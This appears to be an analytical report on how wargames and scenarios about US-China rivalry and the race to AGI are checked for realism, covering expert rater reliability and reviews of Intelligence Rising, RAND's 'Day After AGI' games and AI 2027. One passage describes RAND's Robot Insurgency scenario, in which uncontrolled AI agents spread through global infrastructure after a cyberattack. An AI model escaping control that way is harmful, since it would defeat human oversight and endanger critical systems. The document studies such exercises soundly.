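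Replacing the human Red team with a language model, as the institute later did in the Arctic game, does not necessarily solve the problem, because Americans still wrote the prompt and their assumptions about Russia shaped its weights. Jaffer and Jones suggest that a Chinese-developed model might one day play China. Such a model might reflect more Chinese writing, but its developers would have trained it as a general assistant, so there is no particular reason to expect it to reason like the Politburo.

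### What Chinese participants notice

Some of the best evidence for the value of regional expertise comes from games with Chinese players. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) draws on crisis simulations between American and Chinese teams in which Swaine, a scholar of Chinese security policy, took part. In one, the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the centre of the crisis to reduce tension. To the Americans' complete surprise, the Chinese team saw this as escalation, because the carrier was now beyond the range of Chinese missiles while its aircraft could still reach the area.

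In another simulation, a Japanese ship shared its name with an Imperial Japanese warship that took part in Japan's aggression against China in the 1930s. The Chinese players were offended and became less flexible, and the Americans did not know why. An American designer could have checked every technical detail of the ship and still missed the significance of its name. In the carrier case, by contrast, a military analyst could compare the missile and aircraft ranges once someone had thought to look at the move from the Chinese side.

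The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual current to August 2026, draws on more than fifteen years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. Several of its observations bear on game design. American leaders tend to take silence from Beijing as hostile, but Chinese leaders often don't reply until they have agreed among themselves on what caused the crisis and how to handle it. Chinese players consider warships more provocative than coast guard ships, while Americans look mainly at what the ships do. In some simulations, Chinese players would let foreigners search for missing crew in waters China claims but would not let them recover the aircraft or vessel.

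Each turn in the 2023 Taiwan game took about forty minutes, and the China team responded in every one, so the game could not show what might happen if Beijing stayed silent. A China specialist might have suggested a rule that let the China team say nothing for a turn.

It is harder to say how a Chinese team would have reacted to the two American committees. The Quincy Institute finds that Chinese leaders sometimes escalate disproportionately over sovereignty, so the human committee's threats might have provoked China instead of deterring it. But according to the manual, Chinese leaders also pay more attention to American military moves than to diplomatic signals, which fits the American-staffed China team's dismissal of GPT-4's diplomacy. Some of that team's choices might therefore have survived a specialist's review, despite the mirror-imaging.

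Chinese participants don't reliably show how China's leaders would act either. The organisation that led the Chinese side of these simulations has ties to the People's Liberation Army, and its participants may have wanted to send Washington a message as well as play honestly. Xi Jinping himself did not take part. The Quincy Institute also advocates restraint in US foreign policy, and examples of Americans misreading China support its case. The examples show that such misunderstandings can happen, but neither publication reports how often they occurred across all the simulations.

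### When the specialist brings a stereotype

A specialist who corrects one false picture of a country can introduce another. In her conference slides *Wargaming and red-teaming* (2025), Natalia Zwarts, who leads wargaming research at RAND Europe, lists among common problems that Red players adopt a historical persona and act out stereotypes instead of the reality. She adds that players are drawn to extremes and choose either the most logical or the most aggressive option. These are a practitioner's observations, and the slides give no figures for how common the problems are.

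Her warning applies to the proposed changes to the Arctic game. After specialists objected that the simulated Russia was too rational, NSI suggested adding sensitivity to humiliation, triggers for brinkmanship and a profile of the leader's behaviour. If these additions are accurate, they will improve the next simulation, but they could also turn the simulated Russia into a caricature that lashes out whenever NATO offends it. If the same specialists then approve the model because it matches their own description, their approval will show that the designers followed instructions, not that Russia behaves that way.

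In August 2025, 25 experts met at Syracuse University to plan an invasion of Taiwan from Beijing's point of view. About half of them specialised in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) reports that most participants had assumed China would open a war with a surprise attack on US forces. Once they had to plan the war themselves, they saw little sense in such an attack, because Washington might stay out if China did not attack Americans first. Michaels and Williams think many American games start with one because designers need a way to get the fighting started. If so, the attack is there for the designer's convenience rather than as a judgement about China, and a China specialist is well placed to challenge it.

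But the participants disagreed sharply on whether China would blockade Taiwan and whether time was on Beijing's side. A designer who had consulted only one of them might have heard a confident answer without learning that others rejected it. Michaels and Williams admit that the group may have overcorrected for American misunderstandings, and that nobody had access to classified Chinese plans. They designed the exercise because they worried that American analysts neglected Beijing's thinking, and that motive may have encouraged participants to look for an unconventional answer.

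There is still a strong case for including regional specialists, because designers are unlikely to discover on their own what a ship's name means or that the GRU is missing. The case for letting one specialist decide how a country would behave is much weaker. Zwarts recommends that several Red teams compete to produce a range of options, and that designers compare how each team approached the problem.

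Combining regional and military knowledge also helps. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, published by the maritime security think tank CIMSEC, an experienced Red player describes the role as understanding how the adversary thinks about war and then using that understanding to fight in the adversary's style. A scholar of Chinese politics may understand the leadership well but not know how long it takes to load an invasion fleet, while a naval officer may have the opposite problem.

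Even a good China specialist may need help with the vocabulary in a game about an AI race. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the American and Chinese experts realised early on that they lacked shared definitions of key AI terms, which limited how precisely they could understand each other, and they wrote a glossary together. The dialogue was not a review of a game, but the glossary suggests a useful check for one. If the briefing for both teams uses a term such as "AGI", a Chinese specialist in AI policy could say whether officials in Beijing would understand it as the designers do.

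## How reliable are experts when they judge realism?

Without ratings from NSI's reviewers, nobody can measure how much they disagreed about the simulated Russia. Better data come from an experiment, though it covered infantry combat rather than strategy or AI. For *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (2004), Goerger, Darken and McGinnis asked 182 US Army officers to judge whether simulated soldiers behaved properly. The experiment is more than twenty years old, but it had a large panel that watched the same events and an answer key, both of which reviews of wargames usually lack.

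### The infantry experiment

The officers were lieutenants and captains on a career course at Fort Benning, Georgia, and all had experience of urban warfare. In groups of 20 to 30, they watched on a screen as a combat simulation called MANA moved individual soldiers through two attacks and one defence. The simulation was set in a model of McKenna, a 28-building training village at the base that the officers knew.

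Each officer filled in a worksheet of 159 questions. The researchers had adapted it from the Army's training plan for infantry platoons and squads, which sets out what soldiers must do to perform each task to standard. Most questions covered the small steps within a task. Others covered whole tasks and scenarios, and four called for overall judgements, two of them about the quality or realism of the behaviour. The answer key had an assessment for every question.

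The researchers told some officers that they were watching real soldiers' movements and told the rest that they were watching a simulation. Believing it was a simulation might make officers harsher or more lenient, but the number who showed a bias did not differ significantly between the groups. Goerger and colleagues concluded that the Army's worksheets work as well for simulated soldiers as for real ones. However, the officers' belief did affect some results, including how closely their overall judgements matched the key.

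### Four biases

Thirteen per cent of the officers gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions, which the researchers call performance bias. One officer answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt that the simulation did not show him enough to judge. He may have been honest, but the researchers count "no opinion" as a failure to answer, so their definition covers careful reviewers as well as uncooperative ones.

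Sixteen per cent of the officers showed anchoring bias, meaning they stuck to a first impression despite later evidence. The simulated soldiers performed the second task incorrectly, and officers counted as anchored if they had passed the first task and still passed more than 90 per cent of what followed the second. The researchers applied a similar rule to officers who began with a failing grade and kept failing almost everything. A reviewer who admires the opening briefing of the Aldia–Berun game could approve a bad theft rule in the same way.

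Confirmation bias was the most common bias, at 30 per cent. The term usually means favouring evidence for what one already believes, but here it covers officers whose overall verdicts conflicted with their own detailed scores. Such a conflict can be reasonable. For example, an officer might pass a squad on nine steps out of ten but fail it overall because it fired on its own side in the tenth. Goerger and colleagues suggest letting reviewers give extra weight to the steps they consider most important, which would make this reasoning visible.

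Only 3 per cent showed contrast bias, in which a reviewer turns against an initial judgement and undervalues the evidence for it. One officer was harsher than the key on 9 of his first 45 answers. After watching the badly performed second task, he was harsher on 65 of the remaining 114.

Altogether, 97 officers (53 per cent) showed at least one bias. The researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and took an average of 0.667 or more to mean that the behaviour was valid. With everyone included, the two questions about quality or realism averaged 0.636 and 0.654, just below the threshold. Removing the 97 raised both averages above it, to 0.763 and 0.778. The remaining officers' answers were also about twice as close to the key on average, though this is partly circular, because the researchers used departures from the key to identify contrast bias.

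A sponsor could abuse this procedure by labelling a scenario's critics as biased. Anyone who plans to exclude reviewers should therefore set the rules for doing so before seeing the ratings.

### Consistency, accuracy and the rating scale

The officers held similar ranks, were taking the same course and watched the same screen, yet the researchers found their answers inconsistent with one another on 50 of the 159 questions. Differences in background probably explain little of the disagreement.

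The rating scale mattered a great deal. Some groups could only pass or fail the soldiers, while others used a five-point or seven-point scale. On the overall questions, the pass/fail groups averaged between 0.78 and 0.94, and the other groups between 0.43 and 0.70. Part of the gap comes from the scales themselves. Suppose ten officers think the soldiers did fairly well and would all choose 5 on a seven-point scale. If the points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, their average is 0.67. With the same opinions but only pass or fail to choose from, all ten would choose pass and the average would be 1. Likewise, when 90 per cent of reviewers say a scenario is realistic, many of them may think it only fairly realistic.

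Officers who used a pass/fail scale were more consistent and closer to the key on whole tasks, scenarios and overall questions. But the seven-point scale did better when officers moved from judging single steps to judging the task those steps made up.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the key, and the paper does not explain who wrote the key or how. The key at least had a firm basis in the Army's written standards. Reviewers of a game about an AI race have no such standards, so they are probably less consistent than these officers, although an experiment on infantry tasks cannot show by how much.

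### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never notice the same problem. Suppose each reads the same 100 scenarios and approves 90, with these results:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 83 | 7 |
| First reviewer rejects | 7 | 3 |

The two experts agree on 86 per cent of the scenarios, 4 percentage points more than we would expect by chance. If each had approved 90 of the 100 scenarios at random, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent on average and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent.

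Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows why the kappa of 0.22 is so low. Of the 17 scenarios that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only three.

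Kappa becomes hard to interpret when reviewers reject very few scenarios. If two reviewers each reject five of 100 scenarios, with no overlap, they agree on 90 per cent of the scenarios, but kappa is about −0.05. Something similar happened in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), where three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients from different systems. They mostly preferred the same system, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was −0.06.

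The researchers therefore also reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two reviewers in the table, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent and gives a score of about 0.83, compared with 0.22 for kappa. Both calculations are correct, so a published agreement score means little unless readers can see how often the reviewers approved and rejected. If all reviewers approve everything, as they did for the nuclear benchmark's subset, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

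### Newer measurements

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) gives a rough idea of how well officers agree when they have doctrine to work from. The study tested how well language models analyse a military crisis before planning begins. To check the scoring, four planners with professional military education each scored the same 190 pass/fail items on the models' written analyses. One of the benchmark's questions is whether an analysis recognises the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for regime change later.

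Fleiss' kappa for the four planners was 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 of the 190 judgements. They were only checking a text for specified points, which ought to be easier than deciding whether a whole scenario is realistic. Some of the disagreement came from confusing questions. On certain items, "pass" meant that the analysis had made a mistake, and agreement was lower on those items.

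Clearer standards seem to help. In *SimuVerity* (2026), a test of AI systems that build engineering simulations, two experts independently rated 30 results against written specifications. The correlation between their rankings was 0.87, where 1 means identical order. This figure is not directly comparable with kappa, and some easy cases raised it, since 12 of the 30 results had scored zero on an automatic test.

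The same experts can agree more on one type of question than on another. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), experts reviewed medical students' conversations with simulated patients. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84 when they classified the purpose of a student's remark but 0.56 when they judged whether the student needed help. By analogy, reviewers of the Aldia–Berun game would probably agree more on whether the briefing mentions the chip supplier than on whether Berun's leaders would risk a theft.

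A realism rating is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) gave experts 50 interviews with simulated people and 50 with real ones. The simulated people received an average realism rating of 3.51 and the real people 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the rating for real people, a reader might have thought 3.51 mediocre. Designers of a crisis game could use the same method by mixing accounts of real crises, with the names removed, among the simulated ones, although a good historian might recognise them. The method is not available for a game about a race to AGI, because there is no real race to include.

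### Independent ratings

The simplest remedy is to collect written ratings before any discussion, as wargamers already do when they estimate how likely a move is to succeed. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a method from the game designer Tom Mouat in which everyone estimates the odds alone, then reveals their number at the same time. The group uses the median and records the spread.

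Independent ratings are also worth averaging. In the medical interview study, one expert's scores for the students' overall performance had a reliability between 0.58 and 0.66, on a scale where 1 means no random differences between raters. The average of three experts had a reliability between 0.80 and 0.85. A standard formula gives the same improvement. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

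*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.6 and three raters, the result is about 0.82. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated, so it doesn't hold if they have persuaded each other to take the same view. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake they all share.

The spread of experts' ratings may be less informative than wargamers hope. Epstein had four AI judges, not people, rule on 378 actions from a game, and the spread of their estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

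He also measured how often a single AI judge changed a result when it ruled on the same action again with the same dice roll. When the judge set the difficulty freely, 14 to 16 per cent of results changed. When it started from a number set by the rules and could adjust it, only 3 to 6 per cent changed. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and human judges may behave differently. More stable rulings are not necessarily better, and human reviewers who start from the designers' number may anchor on it. Designers of the Aldia–Berun game could ask the cyber specialist to estimate the chance of success before revealing that the rules use one in three.

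### Specific questions

Reviewers usually receive broad questions about realism, at least in medicine, where experts often review simulators. In *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Molzahn, Lopido and colleagues (2025) found no widely accepted framework for such reviews. They counted 1,881 questions across 171 studies, of which 60 per cent concerned realism and only 1 per cent were purely open-ended. Some questions were ambiguous or asked about several things at once, so even sincere answers would be hard to interpret.

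The best evidence for item-by-item questions comes from medical journals. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave a short training module and a detailed checklist to 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial. They identified 86 per cent of the incompletely reported items in trial manuscripts, compared with 20 per cent for the journals' ordinary reviewers.

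The comparison makes the checklist look somewhat better than it is, because nobody had asked the ordinary reviewers to go through those items. The junior researchers also wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the adequately reported items, against 23 per cent in ordinary review. Extra false alarms are probably worth accepting in a wargame, where designers can discuss each complaint with the reviewer.

Training alone has weaker support. Goerger and colleagues recommend training reviewers with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, but they did not test this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 journal reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise.

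Goerger and colleagues also propose describing what each point on a rating scale means. Writing those descriptions can be harder than choosing the questions. Specialists who helped develop the medical tool in *Development of a Simulation Scenario Evaluation Tool (SSET)* initially agreed moderately to almost perfectly on which parts of a scenario to assess, with kappas from 0.44 to 1.0, but their kappas for the rating scale and its descriptions ranged from 0 to 0.49.

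Asking separate questions, instead of asking for a single verdict on the whole simulation, also lets designers find and discard the questions that reviewers cannot answer reliably. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, calculated agreement for each item. Agreement on tone was only 0.29, so the study did not use those ratings as validated evidence.

### Planted errors

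Planting errors in a scenario, such as the landlocked state's naval blockade, can show whether reviewers notice faults, which agreement among them does not. In one study for a medical journal, researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several studies of this kind, no reviewer found every error and some found none.

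Missing information may be especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. The study did not test people or count false alarms, but it suggests that designers should plant omissions as well as contradictions. In the Aldia–Berun game, they could make one copy of the briefing that leaves out the chip supplier and another in which Berun uses chips it has no way to buy.

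The results can also give a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers find four out of ten planted faults and also report twelve genuine ones. If the genuine faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, the scenario began with about 12 / 0.4 = 30, and about 18 remain. That assumption is doubtful, because designers tend to plant the faults they can think of. They also cannot plant errors about questions nobody can yet answer, such as how quickly AGI could design its successor. Planted errors can therefore test whether reviewers read carefully and know the established facts, but not whether they are right about the future.

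### Reviewers from different backgrounds

Adding a second reviewer helps most if the two miss different things. If each finds 40 per cent of the faults and their successes are unrelated, they both miss 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6) and together find 64 per cent. If they always notice the same faults, the second adds nothing. Litvak found a large gain from combining AI reviewers because their errors were only partly correlated.

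Specialists may also be less willing to commit to a judgment outside their own field. In *Think Like a Doctor*, a gastroenterologist rated the simulated patients as "comparable" in 22 of 41 cases, mostly ones unrelated to gastroenterology. Agreement among the three physicians rose sharply when the researchers looked only at the other 19 cases. They attributed the disagreement to limited confidence rather than a real conflict over realism, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the answers.

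A low kappa between an admiral and an AI engineer is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, since each may have found faults the other could not see. It is more worrying between two AI engineers who answered the same question about stolen weights. To compare reviewers within a field, designers need at least two from each, or at least eight people for a game that needs four kinds of specialist.

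## How have games about the race to advanced AI been checked?

In most published accounts of games about a race to advanced AI, experts design, run or play the game but seldom review its scenario as outsiders. Of the projects below, only *AI 2027*, a written scenario, reports comments from a large number of readers. For the others, the case for realism depends mainly on who designed and played the game.

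### Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play exercise that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), four teams play two states and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It may keep either choice secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, based partly on the teams' scores for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power and partly on judgement.

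The AI projects are arranged in a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. Radically transformative AI is at the top. The designers use this term for systems, including AGI, that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The designers turned the role-play into a structured game at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. They held a second workshop in February 2020 and then adapted the game for online play, with help from people who knew about risk communication and game design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention no outside reviewers in their account of the design, so readers can't tell whether anyone who didn't work on the technology tree ever examined it.

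However, real AI progress has since provided an unplanned test of the tree. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than their own median estimates, to make players feel that progress might come sooner than expected. The faster pace also meant the game covered fewer years, which kept the political setting familiar. By 2024 they had found, "to our chagrin", that the game's pace was closer to reality than their estimates.

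This is evidence about timing, since the tree existed before the events. But the designers chose its pace for teaching and convenience, so its accuracy is partly luck and is weak evidence of how well they would forecast the next five years. They also don't list the tree's dates beside the real ones, which would let readers judge how close the match was.

The game was less accurate about who would lead. It concentrated on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft and included start-ups only as outside shocks, but start-ups produced many of the best systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention that the rise of companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta, was hard to represent in the game. This limitation could matter a great deal in a race, because a state can download a rival's openly released model instead of stealing it.

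The designers tested one of their simplifications by adding other teams to the early, unstructured version of the game. They found that actors with no advanced AI research, and no direct control over it, had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. This is a sensible check of content validity, but the result depends on what the facilitator lets the extra team do. For example, a state that makes chips would look decisive if it could stop exports, but unimportant if it could only issue statements.

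### Lessons from three facilitators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence. The team has forms for only 17 of the 43. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Much of the rest depends on memory, including memories of some games played almost four years earlier.

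The three senior facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, supplied the lessons. Alexander Saeri, the paper's fourth author, had not facilitated the games and led the questioning. The group first agreed to ask what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Each facilitator then wrote his answers alone, using the forms from his own games as a reminder. Finally, the three met to group the answers and discuss them.

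Writing the answers separately was good practice, for the same reason reviewers should rate a scenario before discussing it. But the facilitators had been comparing notes for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They report the recurring patterns mostly in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", though they could have taken some counts from the 17 forms.

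A larger problem is that the same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and helped to write the paper. They acknowledge this, and add that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and may have pushed the games' stories in particular directions. Saeri's involvement helps only a little, because he could make the three answer separately but was poorly placed to notice if they had all forgotten the dull games and remembered the ones that ended in war. The paper's summary calls him an independent party, which overstates his independence because he is a co-author. Someone outside the team could have read the notes from a random sample of games and recorded what happened in each. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a separate study will survey and interview players, but it will examine how the game influences them, not whether the scenario is realistic.

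They also cite the players' knowledge as a reason to think the games are realistic. By their count, which includes people still training to enter the fields, at least 39 of the 43 games had some participants with expert knowledge of AI development or governance. In at least ten games, more than half of the players already worked in those fields. The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. The published categories don't include governments or armed forces, though three games are listed under "other".

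Knowledgeable players can object to a scenario, and these players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the players either understood markets well or had trouble imagining an extreme outcome, but don't choose between the two explanations. An economist who had not played could have helped settle which was right, or at least explained what the company would need to succeed.

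### Results that the rules make likely

Some of the reported patterns may come from the game's rules. The facilitators found that governments usually made policy slowly and reacted to problems instead of preventing them. But the facilitators had designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and the limit of two policy actions a turn makes acting early harder. Players could still have moved sooner and mostly didn't, which is weak evidence about how people behave under those conditions but hardly any evidence that the conditions are realistic.

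The ending also depends on the assumption that if several teams deploy radically transformative AI, each rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system spoils the outcome for everyone. If, for example, each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent with one system and 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, with three.

Rolling separately for each company assumes that their failures are independent. If all three companies relied on the same safety research, their systems might succeed or fail together, and the chance of a good ending would stay close to 80 per cent. An AI safety researcher could judge which assumption is better. The choice affects the game's lessons because, according to the facilitators, several teams often reach the top of the tree in the final turn.

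The lessons about China need the most caution. Players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, and the facilitators say they themselves have grown more accepting of China "winning" a race, especially under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. But the players came mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones. Even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether the confident players were any more accurate.

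None of the three facilitators has a listed background in Chinese politics or military affairs. In American-Chinese simulations, one side mistook an aircraft carrier's retreat for an escalation, so it would be rash to draw conclusions about Beijing's priorities from Europeans who played China for an afternoon. A few China specialists could have reviewed the facilitators' notes cheaply.

News coverage can make a game sound like stronger evidence than its designers claim. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. Many of the players were already alarmed. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe that community as very interested in AI risks. They call the game a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring plausible futures, although some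 of their advice is bolder. For example, they suggest that governments should explore nationalising AI companies early.

They would like other teams to develop their own games about AI futures so that people can compare the lessons. RAND, an American research organisation, has produced several such games.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In a "Day After AGI" exercise, a group of 10 to 16 people spends two hours responding to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes runs in which the participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The exercise has two turns, and RAND writes the scenario for both in advance. Since everyone plays the American side, the script determines how foreign governments and AI systems behave.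 This makes the exercises unusually easy to review, because a specialist could check most of what matters by reading the script.

Smith and colleagues' report covers four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario about losing control of AI rather than about a race. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack from an unknown source hits the United States. About a week later in game time, the players learn that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, programs that act on their own, which are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

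RAND chose the players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. A subject-matter expert briefed them on the crisis and took their questions. An expert briefer can make a scenario easier to follow, but may also fill its gaps on the spot, so that nobody records them as faults. The designers could review the scenario with little extra work by writing down each question from the players that the script doesn't cover.

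Smith and colleagues thank only two reviewers, Mike Decker and Emily Yoder, both of RAND, who peer-reviewed the report. Smith and colleagues don't credit anyone outside RAND with reviewing the scenario before play.

They are clear about the intended use, however, which many designers are not. The exercises are supposed to reveal which issues officials would need to understand in such a crisis, which capabilities they would want and which plans someone should write beforehand. A scenario can serve that purpose without being likely. Several of the players' requests, such as backup systems for critical infrastructure, would also be useful against a foreign state, so their value doesn't depend on the premise being right. But the players' fear that an effective response might be nearly impossible depends on how far the agents had spread, which the designers decided. Computer security specialists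 would have to judge whether agents could spread so widely within a week or so of the first attack.

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario is closer to a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), another report in the series, summarises six runs. In the scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company that has passed a threshold it claims represents AGI asks for government support.

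Because the technical claims in this scenario come from people who could be wrong, players can doubt that China will succeed in 12 months without rejecting the premise. A real official would have to weigh the same claim, and Predd and colleagues report that the players did discuss how to judge such claims. The scenario still requires China's leaders to make the decision, and a China specialist might ask why they would choose that sum and that deadline, and how Washington found out. Girven, who writes about the exercises for RAND, describes the moonshot as something that China announces. Unlike a secret decision, a public announcement would be partly a signal to Washington, so a reviewer would need to know which one the players saw.

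The most useful result from Two Moonshots is that players' advice was linked to their beliefs. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The finding can hold even if some details of the scenario are inaccurate, because it is about how people reason from different assumptions. It would be less reliable if the players had only been acting out positions they thought their roles required.

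RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario (2026) draws on seven games played from June 2025 to April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. Note-takers used a standard template in every game, which makes the records easier to compare than the incomplete forms from Intelligence Rising.

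One takeaway is that the campaign worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because its messages were convincing. But the designers wrote the campaign and no team played the American public, so this is the players' informed opinion about why such a campaign might work. Testing it would require surveys or studies of real campaigns. The designers also chose the escalation to physical attacks, one of the most important decisions in the scenario. RAND names no China specialist who reviewed that decision, although some of the academics who played may have had that expertise.

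RAND states that all its research reports undergo rigorous peer review, but this is a review of the reports rather than the games. On its page about the *"Day After" AGI Games* series, RAND calls the crises "plausible" but doesn't say who judged them to be so.

The number of runs can also make the games seem more thoroughly checked than they are. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and RAND now refers to hundreds of simulations. Repetition with new players shows which reactions are common and which belong to one unusual group. It can't correct the script, because every group receives the same one. If China would never attack American data centres over the issues in the Societal Warfare scenario, all seven games of that scenario contain the same error. Girven says that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what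 the exercises can support. He also calls the results a growing empirical base, but they are evidence of how people respond to these scenarios, not of how China or an AI system would behave.

### Tsunami and Breakwater

Two other RAND games deal with relations between states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how geopolitics changes as countries develop and start to use AGI. According to RAND's summary, the game provides insights into how national leaders make decisions while they bring AGI into their societies. Supporting that claim would require players who resemble national leaders, or evidence that the players' choices resemble those that leaders make. In the summary, RAND does not say who played or whether outside experts reviewed the scenario. It does promise lessons on designing such games, which could be useful to other designers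 even if the players did not resemble national leaders.

Breakwater is a game about when a state that fears losing the race might attack its rival's AI industry, by cyberattack, military force or other means. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays. As with Tsunami, the summary doesn't identify players or reviewers, but the wording suits the evidence better because a hypothesis still has to be tested. RAND also asks how beliefs about the timing of AI affect the risks that players accept. Designers of the Aldia–Berun game could test this by telling half of the groups that AGI is two years away and the other half that it is ten. A difference between the two halves would show that the belief affects players, but not that it affects governments.

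Facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw the runner-up attack the leader in "quite a few" games and became much more worried about war as a result. Breakwater, whose rules were written by other people, could also partly check this pattern. If its runners-up attacked the leader too, the pattern would be less likely to come from one team's design, though it might still come from beliefs that both groups share.

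### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is a written scenario, not a game. In it, an invented American company uses AI to speed up its own research while China tries to catch up. The race continues in one of its two endings, and the American side slows down in the other. *AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. More than 100 people gave feedback on it, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

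This is far more outside feedback than the RAND reports or Intelligence Rising's designers describe. But the totals don't show which parts each person read, what they objected to or how the authors responded. The two named fields also cover some parts of the scenario better than others. Technical experts could judge how quickly AI might automate research, but the published count doesn't show how many of the governance experts, if any, knew Chinese politics well.

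The authors also graded their own scenario, which is unusual in this field. In February 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that, on the measures they could quantify, progress had reached about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They could make this comparison because the scenario's predictions included dates and numbers. The unflattering result is a reason to take the exercise seriously, but the check was not independent, and the authors chose how to combine the measures.

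The scenario's predictions about the pace of AI development are easier to grade than its geopolitical ones, because new figures for benchmark scores, revenue and spending on computing come out every few months. The geopolitical predictions concern a small number of decisions, most of which come later in the story. In the scenario, China concentrates its AI research under state control in mid-2026 and its spies steal the American company's most advanced model early in 2027, so a comparison with the events of 2025 could not test either prediction.

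Even perfectly accurate forecasts of the pace of AI progress would not confirm the predictions about those decisions. AI could advance exactly as expected while Beijing chose to negotiate, or bought chips through intermediaries and waited. The prediction that China would steal a system of that power could also be right even if the system arrives at a different time than expected, but nobody can test that prediction until such a system exists.

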